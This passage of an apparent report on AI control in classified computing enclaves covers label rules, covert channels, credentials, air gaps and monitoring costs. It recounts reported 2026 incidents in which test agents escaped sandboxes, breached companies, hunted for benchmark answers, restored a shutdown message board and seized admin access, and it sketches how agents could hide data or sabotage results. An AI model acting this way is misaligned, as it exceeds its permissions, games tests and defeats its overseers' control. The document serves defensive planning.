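Over the next few years David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, put the rules for such a monitor into mathematical form. Every file and every running program carries a label, which consists of a level (such as Secret) and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's set:

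(level₁, set₁) dominates (level₂, set₂) if level₁ ≥ level₂ and set₁ ⊇ set₂.

Secret {A, B} therefore dominates Secret {A} and Confidential {B}. Top Secret {A} does not dominate Secret {B}, because a higher level does not make up for a missing compartment. Many pairs of labels are like this, with neither dominating the other. Four levels and ten compartments allow 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096, different labels.

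A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label, and it may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. Together, these two rules allow information to move to an equal or higher label but never to a lower one.

### Why the write rule exists

The read rule applies ordinary need-to-know to computers. The write rule is stranger, since it stops a program running at Top Secret from saving a memo as Confidential. Paper offices have no such rule because they trust a cleared person to leave the secrets out of the memo. The designers of secure computers did not trust that person's software to do the same.

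Anderson explains the reason with the example of a text editor. Suppose an institution's staff adopt a useful editor that an outsider wrote. When a physicist opens a secret file in it, the editor runs with the physicist's rights, so the read rule does not stop it from also copying the file to a place where its author can collect it. The study credits D. J. Edwards, a panel member from the National Security Agency, with identifying this attack, called a Trojan horse. The write rule blocks the attack because the editor can only copy the file into one with a label at least as high as the original's, which the editor's author is not cleared to open.

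The history of Multics, an operating system more secure than others of its day, supports this emphasis. Air Force testers found serious flaws in it in the 1970s. Karger and Schell (2002) judged in *Thirty Years Later* that the individual flaws mattered much less than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection.

The 1972 panel also worried about people, mainly what it called the malicious user, someone with a low clearance who can write programs on a machine that also holds more sensitive data. The panel chose this term partly to avoid arguing about whether such a person was a foreign agent or merely disgruntled. The Apollo memorandum's definition of insider risk similarly leaves out intent. The usual response was to give everyone on the machine the same clearance, but Anderson observed that this removed the internal threat only "by definition". The study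 also mentioned Martin and Mitchell, two cleared National Security Agency employees who defected to the Soviet Union in 1960.

Designers of classified computing systems trust people up to the limit of their clearance, but they do not trust software even that far. They therefore already assume that code may act against its operators, which is the first assumption AI control makes about an agent. A security officer who works with these rules will probably find it easy to accept that an AI model could be hostile, as long as the officer thinks of it as software and not as a new colleague.

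### User, program or both

The 1972 study does not settle whether an agent is a user or a program, because it defines a subject as anything that can access the system's resources, "such as a user or a program". If an agent counts as a user, the institution vets it and then relies on its judgement about what belongs in a less sensitive document. If it counts as a program, the write rule applies to it without exception.

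An agent runs on somebody's behalf and exists in as many copies as its operators want, like any program. It also interprets vague instructions, decides what to do next, and writes and runs new code, like a user. The panel most feared the ability to write code. Anderson explains that a user with full programming ability has nearly every tool needed to break into a system, while a user who can only send preset queries has far fewer, though still some. Terrier, the document assistant at Los Alamos, is fairly close to the query systems that the panel thought feasible even on 1972 machines. An agent that edits simulation code is closer to general programming, which the panel thought no machine on sale could safely offer to users with mixed clearances.

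The cautious approach is to apply the stricter rules for users and for programs to an agent. It would have its own identity and record, as a user does, and be subject to the write rule, as a program is. It would also have no more rights than the person it works for, which Anderson required of every program running on a user's behalf, including the operating system's own services.

An agent should also have no part in deciding who may see what. The reference monitor that makes these decisions has to be small enough to test completely, and Anderson rejected a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions as too large. A model with billions of weights is much further from meeting this standard. If an operator instructs an agent never to show material from compartment B to people in compartment A, the agent may well comply, but the instruction doesn't enforce the restriction.

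In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) describe a hypothetical AI assistant at a US intelligence agency. It receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing, and only some of the lines carry classification markings. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks for a summary. They think the assistant should summarise only the lines marked Secret or below and send proposed markings for the unmarked lines to a human classifier. They list ten permissions that the assistant might have and would withdraw two, the permission to add its proposed markings to the notes and the permission to use unmarked lines in a summary.

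These restrictions address the errors that Pistillo and colleagues consider, which involve the unmarked lines. But their assistant still reads Top Secret lines and writes for a Secret reader, which the write rule forbids any ordinary program to do. The secrecy of the marked lines would depend on the model's ability and willingness to keep two sets of facts apart in one text.

Splitting the job would be safer. A simple filter could keep only the lines marked Secret or below, one copy of the model running at Secret could summarise them, and another running at Top Secret could propose markings for the human classifier. Neither copy would need an exemption from the write rule. But the markings would have to be typed, or entered by a person, because reading handwriting would take a model.

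### An agent that has read both compartments

Suppose everything on the cluster from the first section, which has 40 agents and two compartments, is Secret. If one agent compares simulation results from compartment A with results from compartment B, it has to run with the label Secret {A, B} to read both.

| Label of the file | May the agent read it? | May the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret {A} | Yes | No |
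| Secret {B} | Yes | No |
| Secret {A, B} | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret {A, B} | No | Yes |

Suppose the agent finds a wrong unit in a routine that belongs to A. The people who maintain the routine have access only to A, so the agent cannot write to any file that they can read. This blocks a message reporting the error even if it is a single line with nothing from B in it, because the operating system compares labels and does not interpret the text. A person with access to both compartments has to read the message and release it by giving it the lower label.

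This puts a human check where information from B could leak, as AI control would recommend, but the check takes time. If ten agents worked across both compartments and each wrote 20 messages a day for readers cleared only for A, reviewers would have 200 messages to release. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, enough for more than six full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 208 people needed to review every action on the cluster, but they would all need access to both compartments, which only a small group has. They would be under constant pressure to approve messages without reading them properly.

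Labels also protect secrecy much better than correctness. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wrote that a program can harm its user by doing its job badly or by leaking the data it receives. Bad work produces wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. Lampson saw more hope for technical safeguards against leaks than against bad work.

The two rules can even be unhelpful against bad work. They allow a program in A to write to a file labelled {A, B} that it cannot read, so it could damage data without seeing them. Many systems prevent this by allowing a program to write only to files with exactly its own label.

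The first section ended with a case in which a tidy-looking revision in compartment A shifted the results in compartment B. This can happen without breaking either rule. A person may have released the routine's output to B, or the program in B may run with both compartments in its label. In either case, the labels do not reveal the bad revision.

### Hidden channels

The two rules cover files and messages, but programs that share a machine also affect one another in ways not intended as communication. Lampson called these covert channels. He also listed two more obvious routes: storage that several programs can reach, and legitimate outputs such as the bill for using a program. Storage is fairly simple to control once designers have found all of it. Covert channels are harder to control because almost everything a program does slightly affects the machine it shares. To remove that effect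 entirely, the operating system would have to make each program use the machine in a fixed pattern, by slowing it down or adding pointless work.

Lampson thought preventing all leakage was possible in principle but would take a lot of resources. He suggested that people who could accept some leakage take the easier approach of limiting how much information a channel could carry. Designers of secure systems have mostly followed this advice. Lampson also doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so designers can limit only the channels someone knows about.

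Limiting how fast a program can leak data protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one bit per second, a program would need about 46,000 years to leak 180 gigabytes, the lowest estimate of what the CIA lost in 2016. At the same rate, it could leak five pages of text in a day and a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. To protect keys, or one crucial dimension of a weapon, designers need stricter limits or separate machines.

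AI agents' legitimate outputs are probably a bigger concern than their covert channels. A report of several pages can carry far more information than its reader notices, and the person who releases it can check only its apparent meaning. Lampson proposed restricting the bill's format until it could carry only a few bits or tens of bits, and an enclave could do the same with agents' messages. If the agent that compares A with B may send A's maintainers only a form with ten yes-or-no answers, each form carries at most ten bits, whatever the agent is trying to do. A reviewer could also release such a form in seconds. But the maintainers would lose the explanation of what went wrong, often the most useful part of an agent's report.

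### Memory and sub-agents

Lampson wrote that a confined program "must be memoryless", meaning that it must keep nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect one customer's data and later pass it to another. AI agents often keep notes between tasks because remembering earlier faults helps them find new ones sooner. These notes should carry the label of everything the agent had read when it wrote them.

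Such labels only grow. An agent that works in a different compartment each day from Monday to Friday, and keeps all its notes, will have five compartments in its label by the end of the week. From then on, only people with access to all five can read what it writes, unless a reviewer releases it.

The obvious remedy is to keep separate notes for each label and start every task with a fresh instance, a new running copy of the model given only its instructions and the notes for that label. An agent has an advantage over a person here because running a model does not change its weights. If one instance reads a file in compartment B on Monday, a fresh instance on Tuesday has no information from that file unless somebody gives it the notes. A scientist who read the same file would still know its contents, and the institution would have to rely on the scientist's promise not to repeat them.

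Agents also pass work to one another. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian agency wrote with five others, including the US National Security Agency, some systems create sub-agents by themselves to handle parts of a task. Lampson's rule of transitivity already covers this case. If a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, the called program must be confined as well. (By "trusted" Lampson meant that the customer believes the program will not leak data or help another program to do so, which is narrower than what AI control researchers mean by a trusted model.)

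A sub-agent's label must cover everything its parent has told it, and the parent's label must cover everything in the sub-agent's reply. The operating system or the scheduler should assign these labels, not the parent, because otherwise an untrusted model would be setting the limits on its own sub-agents.

Agents may set up shared storage that nobody planned. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI models created an internal message board where they pooled information, and found a way to restore it after people shut it down. On a machine with mandatory labels, such a board would be labeled like any other file, so an agent in compartment A could not read what an agent in compartment B posted there.

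### Weights trained on restricted data

A fresh instance does not help if the model learned the secrets in training. This is becoming a practical question at the weapons laboratories. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a shared language model called Chandler, after a city in Arizona that symbolises a central point between them. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how they trained it without exchanging their data. The method, federated learning, works in rounds. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own computers with its own data and sends out only the updated weights. Software averages the three sets of weights into a single model, which goes back to the laboratories for the next round. In the standard version of the method, the average gives more influence to sites with more data:

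new weights = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three laboratories' weights and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of their data sets.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), an August 2026 presentation, describes the state of the project. The team starts from open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, mostly from the Llama 3 family. To test whether federated training works as well as ordinary training, the researchers split about 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) of public scientific papers among the three sites. An 8-billion-weight model took 45 hours to train with all the papers in one place and 28 hours with the federated method. The federated run of the largest model was still in progress. The team also has real laboratory data, initially about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

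None of this shows that Chandler has learned classified information, but NNSA wants to train models on it. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the program that funds the project, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets".

The label rules treat weights as a file that a training program writes after reading the data, so weights trained on A should carry the label {A}, and the average of weights trained on A and on B should carry {A, B}. The same applies to federated learning, which prevents anybody from copying the data directly but still trains the model on them. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Sandia Lab News reports that preventing Chandler from memorising or repeating the laboratories' data is still a subject for research. Carlson deals with the engineering problems, such as memory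 use and synchronisation, and gives no measurements of memorisation.

The weights have enough room to store the data, though this does not show that they do. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes. At roughly four characters per token, Sandia's first set of real data comes to about 0.6 gigabytes, so the model is more than 200 times as large.

The laboratories permitted the exchange of weights through a memorandum of understanding between the executives of their computing programs. In terms of the label rules, this memorandum is a release decision. The person who releases a message from the hypothetical cluster can read it first, but nobody can read 130 gigabytes of weights, so the executives had to give general approval in advance, based on their confidence in the method.

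Terrier's approach is safer in this respect, because its documents stay outside the model and the system checks a user's rights to each file before returning it. But a system like Terrier cannot tell users about documents they are not allowed to see. Carlson gives this as a reason for training a shared model, since the laboratories' data are hard to share "but the knowledge is useful". The project is attractive because it carries knowledge across a boundary that documents cannot cross, but the write rule exists to prevent that transfer.

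A reasonable compromise would be to train shared models only on material that all their users may see, and to provide compartmented documents only through retrieval. If an institution does train a model on compartmented data, every instance of that model should carry the data's full label from the moment it starts.

### One instance per compartment

Where the weights contain no compartmented data, an enclave can run separate instances in each compartment. In the hypothetical cluster, 20 agents might work only in A and 20 only in B. They would still share any fault in their common model, but the separation would limit the damage. An agent in A could leak only what A contains. It could not use B's data to work out the purpose of the whole project, or pool what it had learned about the overseers with the agents in B.

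This is a considerable gain for AI control, and it comes from rules that many enclaves already enforce. But much of the work that laboratories want agents to do crosses these boundaries. A weapon's behaviour depends on its materials, explosives and electronics, and people who know about one of these may have no access to the others. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the shared-model project aims to shorten modernisation work that now takes more than a decade by building models for use at all three laboratories. An agent that can see only one compartment will miss problems that arise between compartments, as human teams already tend to do for the same reason.

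The label rules also handle combined facts poorly, because a combination can be more sensitive than its parts. If an agent reads two Secret files, its output is labeled Secret, even if their combined contents ought to be Top Secret. Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* points out that the Pentagon's own doctrine warns about aggregating data.

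Access rules that label documents one at a time can miss what the documents reveal in combination. This weakness was tolerable with human readers, since few people read enough to make many such connections, but an agent can read everything its label allows. Terrier's two million documents form about two trillion pairs, and no classification officer has considered what each pair might reveal. An agent could obey every rule, stay inside its own compartment, and still produce something its readers should not see. Checking its inputs would not catch this, so somebody has to review its conclusions.

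An enclave should therefore use separate agent instances for each compartment by default and treat an agent that crosses compartments as an exception. Such agents could have narrow tasks, run only briefly, and return results in restricted formats. Their logs would contain information from both compartments, so fewer people would be allowed to read them.

### Credentials and borrowed authority

These rules all assume that the computer knows which program is acting and for whom, but many agents log in as their users. This misleads investigators, as the previous section described. It also defeats the access rules, because an agent with a scientist's login has all of the scientist's rights, including those its task does not require.

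Giving an agent its own credentials solves this problem but can create another. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation whose purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes control of a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a legitimate agent carried out each step. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the hypothetical cluster, a scientist with access only to A could cause the same problem by asking an agent with access to both compartments about B.

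Operating systems had this weakness long before there were agents. Anderson observed that on most systems of 1972, a service inside the operating system could not identify its caller. It ran with the operating system's full rights and could not check whether the caller was entitled to make the request. The panel proposed limiting each service to the rights of the user it was serving at that moment.

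An agent's credential should identify both the agent and the person it is working for, and the agent should be allowed to do only what both of them may do. If the agent has access to compartments A and B but the person has access only to A, the agent should have access only to A for that request. The system also has to check each action as it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer applies. It also warns against credentials that never change or that several agents share, since anyone who steals one can pose as a legitimate agent.

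The same guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The National Security Agency co-wrote it, yet the Pentagon already lets agents handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Either the department believes its controls justify an exception, or demand for agents has outpaced the advice.

A reported incident at the Pentagon illustrates the danger of borrowed credentials, although the company involved disputes it. Vittoria Elliott of WIRED broke the story on 29 October 2026, citing sources, and Constantin (2026) followed two days later with *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months*. A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system, which several intelligence agencies use, runs on NIPRNet, the department's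 network for unclassified information, and holds data that officials must review before release.

According to WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrator rights and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also needed internet access for its work, and over two months it appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged the site as high-risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. Contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but the sources said Accenture did not report this one at first.

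Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who investigated. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks. The account therefore depends on WIRED's sources, and Constantin did not verify it independently.

If the account is accurate, the agent was apparently doing its assigned work, with rights that nobody had approved for an AI model. Nothing in the account suggests that it was misaligned. The write rule would have forbidden the transfer, because a public website has a lower label than the data on the system. But that rule helps only if the system applies it to internet connections as well as files. A policy of separate credentials for agents might not have helped either, since the system would have seen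 a valid login from a person entitled to use it. To prevent this, an enclave needs a login that its users cannot lend to a program, such as one that requires a physical card and a person present to use it.

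## Air gaps: what isolation stops and what it costs

The agent in the reported Pentagon leak could send passwords to an outside website because it had an internet connection. On Venado, which has none, the same agent with the same borrowed login would have had nowhere to send them. The best argument for an air gap is that it works even when somebody has set the permissions badly. But a research enclave cannot be completely isolated, because its scientists need new software and data, and their results have to reach people elsewhere. Every enclave therefore has some way of moving data in and out, and what an agent could do from inside depends a good deal on how those transfers work.

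### How data cross the gap

The oldest way to get files into an air-gapped enclave is to carry them in. An employee copies a file onto a disc or drive at an outside computer, scans it for malicious software on a dedicated machine, records the transfer and loads the file inside. Many sites prefer write-once discs, because a reusable drive that carries an update in can also carry data out. OpenAI used the same procedure to bring a larger file into Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

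A one-way link, or data diode, removes the need for a courier. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The receiving end cannot transmit, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software on either side does. This also means the receiver cannot confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender adds extra data that allow the receiver to detect and repair errors.

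A diode that points into the enclave lets patches and datasets in but no secrets out, so it is a hardware version of the write rule for labelled files. Diodes can also help with oversight inside an enclave. If the cluster where agents work sends its logs through a diode to a separate machine, no agent on the cluster can alter them once they arrive. The receiving machine has to be cleared for everything on the cluster, or secrets could leak to it through the diode.

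Cross-domain solutions handle the harder transfers, especially those from a more secret network to a less secret one. Typically, a device called a guard sits between the two networks and opens each file, checks its label and format, searches for forbidden terms, and rebuilds it in a simpler format to remove anything hidden in it. This works well for structured data. A guard can verify that a temperature reading is a number between 0 and 500, but it can't reliably determine whether a paragraph about plutonium reveals too much.

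A person usually makes that judgement by reading the document before releasing it. Human review and automatic filtering complement each other, since the filter removes hidden data that no reader would see and the reader understands the text. As with messages between compartments, reviewers struggle to keep up, because one agent can write in about an hour what a reviewer needs a whole day to read.

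### Air gaps, restricted networks and sandboxes

Strictly speaking, an enclave with a guard, or even a diode, has a very restricted network rather than an air gap, though officials and journalists often call both air-gapped. A sandbox, which is weaker than either, is a software enclosure, often a virtual machine, that limits what a program can do on hardware it may share with many other programs.

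| Arrangement | What keeps an agent in | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No cable or radio link leads out | People carry data across, or somebody adds a link |
| One-way link | Hardware that can transmit in only one direction | Harmful data arrive in the permitted direction |
| Restricted network | Firewalls, guards and permission rules | A flaw or a wrong setting opens a route |
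| Sandbox | Software around the program | A flaw in that software, or in a service the program may use |

An air gap is easier to check than a software rule, which may stop working after an update. An inspector can trace cables and look for radio equipment, but has to do so regularly because a maintenance laptop can temporarily connect two networks.

An air gap separates an enclave from outside networks, but it does not separate the machines inside the enclave from each other. Some enclaves are very large. NNSA's new cloud for secret nuclear data will link all of the agency's sites, so an agent there could reach a great many computers without using the internet. A laboratory can put sandboxes and restricted networks inside an air gap, and it probably should if it runs agents there.

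### Which harms isolation blocks

Isolation works best against the theft of something large. Suppose the hypothetical cluster with 40 agents runs a model with 130 gigabytes of weights, and its reviewers release 50 megabytes of files a day. Even if an agent filled every released file with hidden pieces of the weights and no one noticed, it would need 2,600 days, or about seven years, to get them all out. As with covert channels, a small secret could get out on the first day.

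People are the weak point of an air gap because they can carry data out by hand. A thumb drive can hold 130 gigabytes, and Chelsea Manning carried files out on a disc. An agent that cannot send data might still persuade or trick someone into carrying it out, so an enclave's rules on removable media help control agents as well as staff.

An air gap also stops the agent from contacting outside systems, so it cannot break into another organisation's computers, take live instructions from an outside attacker, or copy itself to rented machines. Some experts doubt that such copying is a danger anywhere. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees no chance of the most capable models running in the wild, because they need machines that "are functionally supercomputers". This is a fair point about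 the open internet, but an enclave built around a supercomputer already has the hardware that an extra copy would need.

An air gap does not stop an agent from corrupting results. If an agent alters a table of material properties, the simulations that use the table will be wrong, and scientists may put the wrong numbers in a report. The person who reviews the report before release is looking for secrets, so the false numbers leave the enclave with official approval. Isolation may also make the error harder to catch, because outsiders don't have the code or data they would need to repeat the calculation.

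Flawed code can leave the same way. Suppose an agent in the enclave improves a numerical library, and staff export it for colleagues at another site. The release reviewer confirms that it holds no classified data and signs the form. If the library also contains a harmful change, a cleared employee has taken it across the gap, which the agent could not have done, and installed it on machines the agent never had access to.

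The remaining harms happen entirely inside the enclave. An agent could delete files, fill the storage, disable the software that logs its actions, or take over other machines. An air gap does not make any of this harder, and it can slow repairs because somebody has to bring in clean copies of damaged software by hand. Of the four assumptions, the gap mainly supports the last, that overseers can act before harm is irreversible, and it helps much more with leaks than with sabotage.

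### The record of breached isolation

Outsiders have crossed air gaps many times, nearly always with help from the people who move data. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable media and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Meanwhile, it showed the plant's operators normal readings.

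Stuxnet needed no connection back to its makers because they had built the plan into the software. An AI agent would not need one either, and it could adapt its plan to what it found. The false readings matter just as much for AI control because they undermine the assumption that overseers can see what is going on. The plant's staff were watching its instruments, but the readings reached them through equipment that Stuxnet controlled.

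In 2008 malicious software spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, who became deputy secretary of defence the following year, later wrote that it began with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned flash drives, and cleaning the networks took more than a year. The ban was reasonable, but it also removed a convenient way to deliver updates to the machines that needed cleaning.

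In 2021, ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built for isolated networks over some 15 years. All 17 used USB drives. Academic researchers have shown that computers can also leak data through sound, heat or radio emissions, but ESET found no real attack that relied on such methods. An enclave with a limited budget should therefore secure its USB drives before it guards against these emissions.

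These attackers all had to get in from outside. In CSIS's view, air-gapped weapons networks "are not immune to cyberattacks", and the harder it is to penetrate a hardened laboratory, the more attackers will turn to softer targets connected with it. For AI, one such target is the place where a model is trained. Someone who tampers with a model there does not have to cross the gap, because the laboratory will bring the model in.

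### The escapes of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing left their test environments and reached the systems of real organisations. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had internet access switched off. But the sandboxes could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was online. Agents first reached the internet through it on 26 May. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

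The agents were mostly looking for answers to a test of hacking skill. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. During the intrusion, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Some agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and carried on, while others declined to take part.

OpenAI connected the events on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised access to the internet. One of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable,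 because the company used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring.

Less is public about the other companies. Anthropic said that models under test had hacked into three outside companies without detection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The breaches took place between April and July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI incident database entry, attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Google's Gemini also breached three companies. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most of the known cases the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Many researchers at the companies think the true number of escapes that summer could be in the hundreds or even thousands, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal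 agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

In each of these incidents, the model had a route to the internet that its developer had overlooked or believed closed. The incidents are therefore evidence about sandboxes and restricted networks, not air gaps. A true air gap would have kept the models from reaching the organisations they breached.

An air gap would not have prevented what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI, because all of it could happen inside an isolated network. The agents used the package service to exchange messages, overloaded it until it failed, and on 19 July gained administrator access to a research cluster. Many isolated sites also keep a shared store of imported software, which would give agents that are supposed to work separately the same way to exchange messages.

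### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

A test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December gives better evidence of what a model can do inside a network with no way out. The institute builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, to measure how well models can attack them. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run.

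Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models received only an objective, and they designed experiments and built their own tools to reach it.

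The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. The range ran automatic defences, but no security team was watching or responding. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off, and the software had no patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though still no login. Internet access was off throughout.

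Several of these conditions make the result better evidence about an enclave than about an ordinary company. The institute noted that a network wholly on its owner's premises is unusual today, but many enclaves have one. Isolated systems are often behind on patches. An agent that a laboratory has installed already has a foothold inside and usually a valid login. The models also worked without internet access, so cutting an agent off from outside help cannot be the main defence against an attack on the enclave itself.

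Other conditions do limit what the result implies. Zero Energy had nobody on duty, while a weapons laboratory has security staff and user activity monitoring. Zero Energy's Windows network also differs a good deal from a supercomputer. The institute told the models to attack, so the test measured their ability, not how often an agent would try this on its own. The institute also didn't ask the models to get data out past a physical break in the network, so the test provides no evidence that they could.

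Some targets still defeat these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a set of challenges with real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of those rated Hard and none rated Elite. However, a model's failure in such tests should give an enclave's operators little reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, yet OpenAI reports that agents running on it took part in the Hugging Face incident and copied private test data into a public dataset.

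### Mythos and the classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. The agency declined to comment.

An anonymous US official then gave the Associated Press a milder version, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stresses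 that the exercise was authorised and involved no outside breach.

Warner's wording may have merged two separate steps, finding a flaw and breaking in. Without a published report, it is impossible to tell which systems the exercise covered, how much access Mythos had at the start or how much people helped it. The safest reading is that a capable model, given access to classified systems, quickly found weaknesses that their owners had missed or not yet repaired. Neither account suggests that Mythos crossed an air gap.

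IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) reports the doubts of three security specialists. One of them, Jake Williams, considers the attack surface of classified networks "ridiculously low because you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". He is right about foreign hackers, but an agent that a laboratory installs on a classified network already has access. The network may also contain many flaws because its owners relied on nobody getting in.

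In June, Adrian Sanabria said he had seen no evidence of Mythos finding significant security problems without an expert to direct it. By December, the two Astra models had taken over Zero Energy given only an objective, so an enclave can no longer rely on AI needing an expert's direction, whether or not Mythos ever did. Aaron Turner's advice, which has held up better, is to divide classified networks into smaller parts and isolate most strictly the systems that cannot take updates as fast as AI may find ways to attack them.

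### What isolation costs the overseers

Isolation is one reason those systems are slow to update. Suppose an enclave imports patches once a month and tests them for two weeks before installing them. A flaw then stays open for an average of about four weeks after the software's maker publishes the fix, and sometimes for more than six. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less than a day. Testing is still sensible, because a bad patch can stop a whole laboratory's work. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point in September, saying that defenders work on live systems, where a mistaken repair can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. But software makers have been issuing patches at record rates since June, so each week of delay now leaves more known flaws open than before.

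Models inside an enclave also go out of date. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. A model inside an enclave doesn't get this training until someone carries in new weights and the security authorities approve them. The o3 weights that reached Los Alamos in May 2025 predate this training.

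An old model has some advantages for control. It is usually less capable than its successors. It also stays the same, whereas a connected service can change overnight when its developer updates it. The laboratory's test results therefore remain valid, and the staff learn more about the model with each month of use. A laboratory might reasonably prefer a well-studied older model to an unfamiliar new one, as long as it has a way to learn about faults that other users discover.

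Computing power is harder to get. Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to review. An enclave will face the same volume with a fixed number of machines. In the hypothetical cluster, 40 agents take 200,000 actions a day. If a monitor has to read 5,000 tokens to judge each action in context, it will read a billion tokens a day, or about 11,600 a second.

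Without an air gap, monitoring the agents would be cheap. A billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at the average price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and a company whose monitors fall behind can rent more processors within minutes. An air-gapped laboratory has to buy the processors, wait for delivery, inspect them and get approval to connect them, or take capacity from scientists who are already queuing for it. Laboratories will be tempted to check only a sample of actions, or to use a monitor so small that it misses a lot.

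Isolation also limits the choice of models. If an enclave has only one capable model, that model will probably end up monitoring itself, and the assumption that overseers do not share the agent's faults will be false. Operators outside an enclave can choose a monitor from another company in an afternoon, but bringing a second model into an enclave requires another delivery and approval. The open-weight model that Livermore's computing centre already hosts in its classified zone could serve as a monitor if tests showed that it was good enough.

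Finally, an air gap cuts the enclave off from the model's developer. Much of what makes a commercial model safe to use is in the instructions and software around it rather than in its weights. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. An enclave that receives only the weights gets none of this protection. It has to ask for the surrounding software as well, and then maintain it without the developer's help.

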